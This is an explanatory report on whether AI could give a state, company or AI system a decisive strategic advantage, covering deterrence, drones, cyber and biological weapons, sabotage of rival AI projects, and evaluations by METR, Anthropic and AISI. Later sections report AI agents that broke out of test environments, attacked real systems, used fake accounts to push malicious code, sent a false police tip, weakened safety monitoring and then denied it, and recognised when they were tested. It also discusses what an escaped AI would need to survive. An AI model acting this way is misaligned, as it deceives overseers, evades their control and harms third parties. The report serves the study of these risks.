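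A disarming attack therefore seems possible for a state that keeps a large lead for years, and very unlikely for one that is only months ahead. But fear of such an attack could be dangerous much sooner. Pimpale warns that rivals might rely more on launch on warning, which would give their leaders less time to recognise a false alarm.

### Drones, cyberattacks and biological weapons

A drone swarm needs motors, batteries, explosives and factories that can keep replacing losses. Many of the parts are ordinary commercial products. Global Security Review describes how a state could use munitions costing less than $5,000 each to exhaust an opponent's air defences and hunt its expensive equipment. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, explains the effect of large numbers partly with Lanchester's laws, which are simple equations for combat. In one version, every unit can fire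 at any enemy unit, and a force's strength is its units' effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number. A side with twice as many drones would then match an opponent whose drones were four times as effective.

AI could improve the design and coordination of a swarm, but a leader would still have to build it and test it against defences that keep changing. Davis compares this to the Red Queen effect, in which competitors must keep adapting just to stay level. Reddy (2026) argues that an early advantage in drones and missiles lasts only until the other side develops countermeasures. A large swarm might defeat a conventional army, but unless it could also reach submarines and silos, it would give the leader subnuclear dominance at most.

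Cyberattacks need the least material, only computers, and the final strike could take minutes. Preparation takes longer because the attacker must find a way into each system and learn what will damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage against power grids and water systems, whose operators may leave known flaws unrepaired for years. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, told a Senate committee in 2025 that AGI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon", according to a Washington Times (2025) story about cyberweapons.

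*Against racing to AGI* notes that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars involving the leading cyber powers. Defenders can repair flaws, isolate important systems and practise working without them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a RAND exercise about an AI-driven crisis wanted rapid AI and cyber analysis, more resilient infrastructure and a response plan prepared in advance. Even a catastrophic blackout might not make the country attacked obey, particularly if its nuclear forces still worked.

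A biological attack would need a laboratory, practical skill and a way to test and produce the agent, so AI advice alone would not be enough. But it would require far more modest materials than a nuclear weapon. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and injured over 5,000 with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to let similar groups do much more harm. They also think attackers have the advantage in biology, because a disease can spread while researchers work on a cure. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for outbreaks and stockpile protective equipment.

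An epidemic could also spread back to the attacker's population, and protecting that population beforehand might reveal the plan. Submarine crews already at sea might escape infection and be able to retaliate. Biological weapons therefore look more likely to give an attacker a major strategic advantage than a decisive one.

### Outgrowing rivals or persuading them

A leader could also try to outgrow everyone else without attacking. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI agents could turn capital into labour, so a country's power would depend less on its population and more on how many AI chips it had. Suppose a country with a quarter of the world's output grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%. Its output would match that of the rest of the world combined in just under five years and be ten times as large in about fifteen.

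This route needs energy, minerals, factories and robots as well as chips. Other countries could withhold materials, block trade or adopt the same technology themselves. *Against racing to AGI* cites work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from earlier general-purpose technologies that a country is unlikely to turn AI into military dominance quickly. Even a country with an economy ten times the size of its rivals' could still lose cities to retaliation. But its wealth could eventually pay for the satellites and interceptors that a disarming attack requires, so industrial growth may be most dangerous as a first step towards such an attack.

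Mass persuasion requires knowledge of the audience and a way to reach it, but no factories. A company with many users could test messages quickly and cheaply. But elections are years apart, opponents can run their own campaigns, and foreign governments can restrict a platform or expose its owner. Winning over a few officials who control an army or a budget might achieve more than changing millions of minds. In Kokotajlo's scenario, a company gains power this way, by lobbying the US government.

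### Mutual sabotage

Rivals might act before they knew whether any of these routes would work. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states would sabotage any project that seemed close to a strategic monopoly, and they call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Rivals would have reason to act whether or not the leader could control its AI, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone and a controlled one would give its owner power over everyone else.

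A rival state could begin by spying on a developer's staff and messages, then secretly corrupt its training data or model. This sabotage might be hard to recognise because training results are unpredictable anyway. If it failed, the state could openly attack power and cooling systems with cyberweapons, fire missiles at data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. A leader could put its data centre underground, though insiders and hackers could still reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

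Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object to MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the United States and China could not hit hundreds of AI sites in each other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to attack, because there is no obvious threshold. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might also be able to prevent the attack. Mazarr points out that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM requires both to be ready to strike first.

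Hendrycks and colleagues think missile attacks are probably unnecessary, so the number of sites matters less if hackers can ruin a crucial training run. But hacking may become harder. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that large projects could use many AI systems to find and fix their own security flaws. If hacking and secret sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a mistaken attack on a data centre could lead to nuclear war. The paper also argues that sabotage is unlikely to hold AI back permanently, because better algorithms and hardware, along with training spread across many places, would eventually let developers go beyond today's frontier without big data centres.

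Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side has reason to defect even though both would do better by cooperating. Cooperation produced the most economic growth, but the dominant result was mutual sabotage. Competition grew worse when the model included wonder weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes. Adding shared dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI made cooperation more attractive. These results depend on the payoffs Root assumed, but they fit both the prediction that rivals would sabotage each other and the critics' fear that the standoff would be unstable.

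Sabotage could easily erase a lead of a few months. It is less reliable against a developer that is years ahead, because that developer's AI systems may be good enough to protect it. Rivals therefore have a reason to act early, when they know least about whether sabotage is necessary.

### Does a race for a decisive advantage defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also the best reasons against it. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. But if rivals understand it, they have reason to attack the project before it is finished. The leader could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not see the importance of superintelligence, did not know about the project or thought they could win the race themselves.

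The leader would also have to keep control of its AI. A system strong enough to defeat the Chinese military would threaten the United States if it escaped. Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage requires an extremely rapid jump in ability, since a gradual one would let others catch up, and that loss of control is most likely during such a jump. Even if the project succeeded, the people in charge of the AI would gain enormous power at home, probably too much for democratic checks and balances to contain.

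The argument is strong against anyone who expects both that superintelligence will be decisive and that the race will be safe. But a government could acknowledge all three dangers and still prefer them to letting a rival win. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might therefore tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. By contrast, Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere.

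Katzke and Futerman believe states can escape the race through an agreement with inspections. In their model, each country would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. They expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Their expectation is less convincing when the companies that train the most capable models also sell them to the public.

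*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion but questions whether winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. Perhaps no single step in AI ability is decisive. A system at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. A very rapid takeoff might not help the leader either, because a country has a decisive advantage only as long as it controls its AI, and rapid progress makes losing control more likely.

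The paper expresses this with payoffs for two countries. The numbers are mainly a way of ranking the outcomes.

| Outcome for one country | Case for racing | *Against racing to AGI* |
|---|---|---|
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the numbers in the middle column, racing is better whatever the rival does. The paper lowers the value of both sides racing because that is dangerous, and it lowers the value of racing alone because a decisive advantage is uncertain. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But even with the revised numbers, racing is better than holding back if the rival races, and at least as good if the rival holds back.

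The case for restraint therefore depends on the paper's further claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival is certain to race if this country does. Taken literally, the revised numbers then favor holding back if the chance that the rival would race anyway is below two-thirds. With the original numbers, that chance would have to be below one-third. The paper thus makes restraint look more attractive, but a government that expects its rival to race regardless would still have reason to race.

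### Preparing without knowing who could win

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about the United States and China approaching AGI. Participants wanted the US government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first. Their views on this question affected how much risk of a crisis with China they would accept to help American AI. Two RAND strategies from 2026 try to avoid assuming one answer.

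*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. If this worked, another country could reach AGI first and still be unable to dominate. Mazarr's similar proposal includes American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that nobody gains an absolute advantage all at once. If takeoff were very fast, this approach would have much less time to work.

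RAND's other strategy, Freedom of Action, aims to keep as many options open as possible. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, summarises it in the newsletter *Import AI 473*. The strategy includes research on AI safety, tools for monitoring AI development and checking that agreements are kept, reform of national security institutions, and emergency plans. RAND compares seven possible strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China, a global halt, and settlements where some people could survive if everything else failed.

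Whether one actor can gain a decisive advantage is one of five uncertainties that affect the choice. If the United States could gain and keep such an advantage, acting alone might make sense, but if AI spreads too easily, nobody could dictate terms to the world. The other four are how near the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, and whether a government can suppress AI programmes at home or abroad. Clark stresses that keeping these options open would be very expensive and thinks current American policy mostly just accelerates AI.

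### Obstacles for a state, a company and an AI system

For a state, the main obstacles are nuclear retaliation and the time its rivals would have to interfere. A major power could build drone factories, satellites and interceptors openly, and might overpower many countries that lack nuclear weapons. To dominate the world, it would also have to disarm or coerce every nuclear power. Unless AI produced an unexpected shortcut, that would require a lead lasting years, well-secured AI projects and leaders willing to take an enormous risk.

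A company that tried to use AI to dominate would face its own government long before it faced a foreign nuclear arsenal. Officials could cut off its electricity or arrest its executives, so its best chance would probably be to gain influence over a government and use the state's forces. It would then face foreign retaliation and sabotage too.

Nuclear deterrence might not restrain an AI system acting on its own. It would have no cities or citizens to protect, and if its copies were running in many countries, a missile might have no useful target. The threat would matter only if the system cared about the computers and people it might lose. But it would need chips, electricity and repairs, and for now people supply all of these.

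Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI hacks humanoid robots, uses them to spread biological weapons and slowly rebuilds infrastructure under its control. The robots would have to keep power stations running and eventually make new chips without human help. An AI that attacked before robots could do this might kill many people and then stop working when the power failed.

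## Could today's AI systems take power on their own?

To take power without human backing, an AI system would first have to run without its developer's permission, then survive attempts to shut it down, and eventually supply its own electricity and hardware. The most thorough public evidence on the early steps is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, examined the agents that four frontier developers were using internally. It found that these agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made one very hard to stop.

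### Means, motive and opportunity

The four companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four.

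AI companies' internal agents are a sensible place to look for problems because they have broad permissions and may be more capable than anything the companies sell. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary on METR's findings, notes that these agents work on the research and infrastructure that will produce the next generation of models.

METR sorted its evidence by means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes what it found under each.

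| | What METR asked | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Means | What harmful actions could the agents take? | They could finish some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth |
| Motive | Would they attempt harmful actions? | They routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no serious bid for long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
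| Opportunity | Could an attempt succeed, given the safeguards? | Monitoring caught many harmful actions, but its quality varied and agents could in principle get around it |

METR judged the agents' means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. One benchmark, MirrorCode, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed versions of this task that would take a person weeks.

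The agents did best on tasks where they could easily check their progress. When rebuilding a program, for example, an agent can run it thousands of times and fix whatever fails. It can't practise hiding from a security team this way, because it gets little feedback until somebody notices it, and then the attempt is probably over. METR found that agents were also poor at modelling adversaries, which is much of what hiding requires. Success on the long software tasks that make headlines is therefore weaker evidence about an AI's chances of escaping than it might seem.

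METR drew its evidence about motive mainly from things agents had actually done, as recorded in companies' public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. It charted each incident by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond its instructions and how hard it had tried to conceal this. Some agents had broken out of their isolated environments or used computing resources without permission. Some had lied to users or erased evidence. METR also considered what companies' training methods reward, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour.

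An agent might start extra copies of itself only to get more computing power for its task, without any aim for what happens afterwards. Wiblin, a podcast host who covered the findings, gives getting more computing power as one possible purpose of a rogue deployment. He says the conclusion applied to all four companies.

The companies' most capable models had much less opportunity to act undetected because none could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. People or monitoring software could therefore read how an agent had approached a hard task. The companies told METR that they had not deliberately trained this reasoning to look legible, which makes it more likely to reflect what the model is doing.

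METR concluded that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. Since one determined company could have stopped them, the agents were far from having a decisive strategic advantage.

### What the companies could withhold

METR discloses the concessions it made to get this access. Any company could have left the exercise at any point before approving the release of its information, and METR would not have told anyone, so the report could be missing a company that disliked its results. The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to the conclusions. Redactions removed some details that supported METR's main claims.

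METR also needed to stay on good terms with the companies, so it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies. But the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only small edits in response.

These concessions make the report a poor guide to which company is most careful. They weaken the overall finding less, since METR had seen the redacted material and stands by the finding. A bigger limitation is that only four companies took part, so the conclusion doesn't cover xAI or any Chinese developer, whose internal agents might be easier or harder to stop.

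METR also did not assess slow or indirect ways of undermining human control, such as an AI gradually steering its developer's decisions, which would not require a rogue deployment. The assessment period ended in March 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

### Anthropic's rating goes from "very low" to "low"

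Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers more recent models. One of its three subjects is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where an AI with access to important systems or decisions acts against its developer's wishes. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February. In an assessment before the August report, it kept that rating but said the risk was higher than before, and described models willing to misbehave to complete difficult tasks. In August it raised the rating to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

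The August assessment includes Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic considers it a noticeable improvement on Claude Mythos 5, its strongest announced model at the time, but a smaller advance than Mythos Preview was in April. Mythos Preview could find large numbers of severe software flaws.

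Anthropic's argument for "low" is structured much like METR's test. The company says that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it considers more likely. It thinks customers' use of its models is less likely to cause catastrophic harm than its own use.

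Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about. The rating therefore depends heavily on such a model being very unlikely to exist.

Anthropic supports that with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their alignment. It says each makes hidden, pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it reaches "very unlikely" only by combining them. That is reasonable if they are mostly independent. But a model that can tell when it is being tested might pass the alignment tests despite being misaligned. If earlier models did the same, both the direct tests and the experience with those models would be unreliable. Anthropic lists this among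 the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that abilities or inclinations change suddenly as models grow.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside opinion by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the process. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR's position as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. In November, with much more access to the company's data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models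 Anthropic had on 15 July was low.

So two organisations, one of them independent, thought in the second half of 2026 that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Their agreement is some evidence, but it concerns only one company, and the October reviewers checked Anthropic's reasoning more than its facts. Nobody published a comparable outside review of all four developers' internal agents after METR's report in May.

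### The newest models

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, after all of these assessments. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, has entries up to 5 November. It includes evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, each before the model's release, but none of the two newer models.

Some narrower evidence comes from tests of whether models misbehave. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks, but OpenAI's documentation also described more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated. In December the security startup Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios that gave AI agents a chance to cheat on a task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while the worst model tested cheated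 in 62.8%.

These numbers are encouraging for the two strongest models, if the models behave the same way outside tests. They don't replace METR's exercise, because an agent that hardly ever cheats might still be able to evade a shutdown. It is uncertain whether METR's limits from March still hold for these models, because the agents have improved a great deal since then, METR expected the limits to weaken, and no outsider has publicly retested those limits.

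### Agents that reached real systems

The incidents of 2026 are a different kind of evidence because nobody staged them. In most of the best-documented ones, an agent attacked a real target during a test of its hacking ability.

Four such cases involved Claude models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and connected to the open internet. While trying to complete the exercise, the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. As is usual in such tests, they were running without the safeguards that normally limit hacking by Anthropic's released models.

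Anthropic was slow to detect the cases. It disclosed three of them on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts. It missed the fourth, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, and found it only in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other cases as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on one Claude model to judge the conduct of others.

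In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two failings in the models. One was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The other was motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons towards the conclusion that suits its goal. For example, a model trying to finish a hacking exercise might convince itself that a suspiciously realistic target is part of the exercise.

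The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave its agents internet access on purpose, so a misconfiguration can't explain what happened there. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst of them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

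AISI's *Incident Report* calls the behaviour sustained and unsanctioned. The institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), counts 19 instances in 122 runs of two challenges between 25 and 28 July. The unsanctioned attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. Most came from Mythos 5, but Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took a couple of unsanctioned actions. AISI had not expected anything this severe. It published its findings on 4 August, a week after the tests ended, so people caught this case much faster than Anthropic caught its own.

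In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government agency sites, during evaluations and internal use. In most of these cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and Anthropic considered the effects minimal. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it.

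In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor. An OpenAI agent also reached systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's president discussed the Hugging Face case in written testimony to the US Senate that month.

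### Was any of this a bid for lasting power?

A system aiming to keep power would presumably try to copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control, collect more money or computing capacity than its task needed, or disable the people and programs that could stop it. Most of the behaviour in these incidents looks different. The agents that Anthropic and AISI studied were trying to solve an assigned exercise and attacked outside systems as a way to do so. That fits METR's finding from the spring that agents took even egregious actions to complete hard tasks, or appear to complete them, but not to gain power for later.

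Two incidents that OpenAI described in October are harder to dismiss. Two agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. A power-seeking system would have reason to weaken oversight, but an overeager one might also do so if the oversight slowed its work. Two cases are too few to tell which description fits better.

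Bostrom's objection that an AI might hide an intention to take over until it could win is fairly weak for the agents of early 2026. Hiding such an intention for months would take stealth and strategic judgement. METR found that these agents lacked both, and one was caught sending a false tip to the police. They would also have had to hide the intention while writing out most of their difficult reasoning where people could read it.

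The objection becomes stronger as models improve, however. Anthropic and AISI both tested newer models after the July incident and found that they behaved better than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum, they already disagree about why. Better training may have worked, or the newer models may have realised more often that they were being evaluated. The problem is shrinking if training was the reason, but if the models recognised the tests, we can learn very little from the results about how they behave when they think nobody is watching.

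One breach went unnoticed for about seven months, and the Australian government was unaware of another for about three months. A system that did want to establish itself somewhere could use that time. METR concluded that agents could not hide a large operation once a company was actively looking for it, which is consistent with these delays because nobody was looking in January.

### What a system would need to hold power without people

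Suppose a much more capable AI system escaped and nobody could find it. It would still fail without people, and how soon would depend on what they stopped supplying.

Without people, AI systems would run out of electricity before anything else. A large AI data centre can use as much power as a city. Power stations need fuel and crews, and grid operators must balance supply and demand second by second. Backup generators typically have enough fuel for a few days at most. Solar panels and batteries would last longer without deliveries, but someone would still have to repair storm damage and replace failed components. AI can forecast demand and help run control software, but no current system runs a power grid and its supply chain without people.

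Repairs are less urgent. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 models on 16,384 graphics chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Faulty chips or their memory caused about 220 of those interruptions. If each of these faults had permanently disabled one chip without it being replaced, the cluster would have lost roughly 9% of its chips a year and still had over 60% of them after five years. Software can route work around broken machines, so an abandoned data centre with reliable power and cooling might keep computing for years. But pumps, fans and power equipment also fail, and one such failure can disable many chips at once.

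To replace people in this work, an AI would need robots that can handle unfamiliar, awkward physical jobs. Robots are improving quickly. Google DeepMind reported in November 2026 that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Repairs are much less predictable than packing parts. Even if a robot succeeded at each step of a repair 96% of the time, it would finish a 50-step job without a mistake only about 13% of the time. It could often try again after a mistake, unless the mistake had damaged the machine. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models steer a simulated humanoid, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The robots would also need repairs, ideally from other robots.

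New chips are the hardest thing to supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and those machines depend on hundreds of specialised suppliers. Making a chip takes months even when everything works. AI systems already help to design chips, but an AI that had to manufacture them without people would need to automate mines, chemical plants and transport as well as the chip factories. It could put this off for years by using existing chips, but it would grow weaker as they failed.

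Like a dictator, an AI could still hold power while relying on other people's labour. It could pay people to keep the machines running, or deceive or threaten them. In Sotala's scenario of a company that follows its AI's advice, thousands of employees would willingly go on maintaining the system. However, an AI that relied on people in this way would be vulnerable if they refused, and it could not kill them or wreck their economy without endangering itself. The need for human labour is therefore a strong obstacle to an AI that wants to get rid of people, but a much weaker one if it wants to rule them. To rule them, it would need strategic judgement and the ability to read opponents, and METR found agents weak in both.

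A rogue agent would also have to get its copies to work together. Secure AI Now notes that METR flagged collusion between AI systems as a growing risk. Copies of one model share the same training, so they might reach the same decision without communicating. At present they are not very consistent. In AISI's tests, the same model, Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Copies that could communicate might act more alike. A rogue agent could avoid the problem by starting new copies with its own instructions, but it would have to find computers to run them on, and METR thought that a company that searched would find any large group of copies.

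Open-weight models are an exception to much of this, because anyone with suitable hardware can run one and no company can shut down every copy. A rogue system built on such a model could survive the loss of any single data centre. For now, the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones, and thousands of owners run copies of them for unrelated tasks.

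## Can today's systems do enough damage to count as a major advantage?

An AI system that could not keep its own power supply running might still do terrible damage. A major strategic advantage requires only the ability to cause a catastrophe, which Sotala defines as at least ten million deaths. Cyberattack and biological weapons are the two fields in which people most often say AI is close to having that ability.

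In both fields, it matters who the attacker would be. A model might help a person or group to attack, the company that built it might use it to attack, or the model might attack on its own initiative. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others, though people often treat it as if it did. For example, if a spy hacks a ministry with a chatbot's help, that doesn't show whether the chatbot would do it unasked.

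### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The software's developers had not known about these flaws, and the model had found nearly all of them without human guidance.

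One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated testing tools had run that line five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Developers had fixed all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

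Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It expected attackers to have a comparable model soon and wanted defenders to repair their systems first. It also said it needed better safeguards to block the model's most dangerous output before it could offer such a model widely. The restriction had some independent support, for example from Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

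A company that sells AI has an interest in describing its product as too powerful to release, so outside tests are more persuasive than the company's own announcement. The best early outside test is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI first used exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

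AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from looking for a way in to taking over the whole network. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process, so an attacker with more money might get further.

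The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders, it lacked common security software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once someone gave it access to their network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

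Another AISI simulation, Cooling Tower, is more relevant to mass casualties because it focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the failure is weak evidence about how well it could attack the equipment itself. Anthropic has also trained stronger models since April.

### More flaws, and some more attacks

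In November 2026, Abdullahi reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the public catalogue of software flaws had gained more than 100,000 entries that year. That was already more than twice the total for 2025.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, is sceptical of Anthropic's warnings. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026), he reported that known attacks had grown much more slowly than the catalogue of published flaws. Newly exploited flaws equalled 2.7% of the flaws published in the second half of 2023, but only 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI, he confirmed real attacks on only 14, or 1.3%. Anthropic said Claude had produced 23,019 findings, but Garrity could trace only 126 to published entries, and attackers had used just one. He concluded that AI's ability to discover flaws had been "overhyped relative to the evidence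 available today", though its effects were real.

This is good evidence that Project Glasswing did not set off a wave of attacks, but much weaker evidence about how much Mythos Preview could help an attacker, because Garrity counted flaws that their finders had mostly reported to defenders. An attacker who kept thousands of flaws secret would add nothing to the catalogue until they used them.

VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published flaws grew by 45%, so the share attacked fell. Attackers also became faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of an attack on it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

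Google's narrower list also shows an increase. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, about two-thirds more per month than in 2025, when it counted 127 all year. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to study published fixes and quickly work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed them. In one case, an AI agent built by a security company found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. A group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups joined within a week.

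Slow repairs are therefore dangerous. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's public ledger of Claude's findings launched in May with 1,611 entries and had not grown by the time of Garrity's report, although more than 150 findings had passed the company's own disclosure deadline. Some of the people who must fix such flaws are volunteers, and a model can find flaws much faster than they can check and repair them.

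### The PHP flaws of October

On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. The flaws could let a stranger run programs on a web server without logging in. Security researchers had reported them after audits that used OpenAI and Google models. This was close to a worst case, because so many websites use PHP and attackers could use AI to study the fixes.

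Attacks began before most people knew about the flaws. The security company CrowdSec blocked one attempt nearly three hours before the public catalogue listed the flaws, according to its *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026). Over five days, CrowdSec saw attempts from 1,187 internet addresses but no mass exploitation. By 22 October another company, Cloudflare, had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attempts, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026). Even so, Japanese banks went offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

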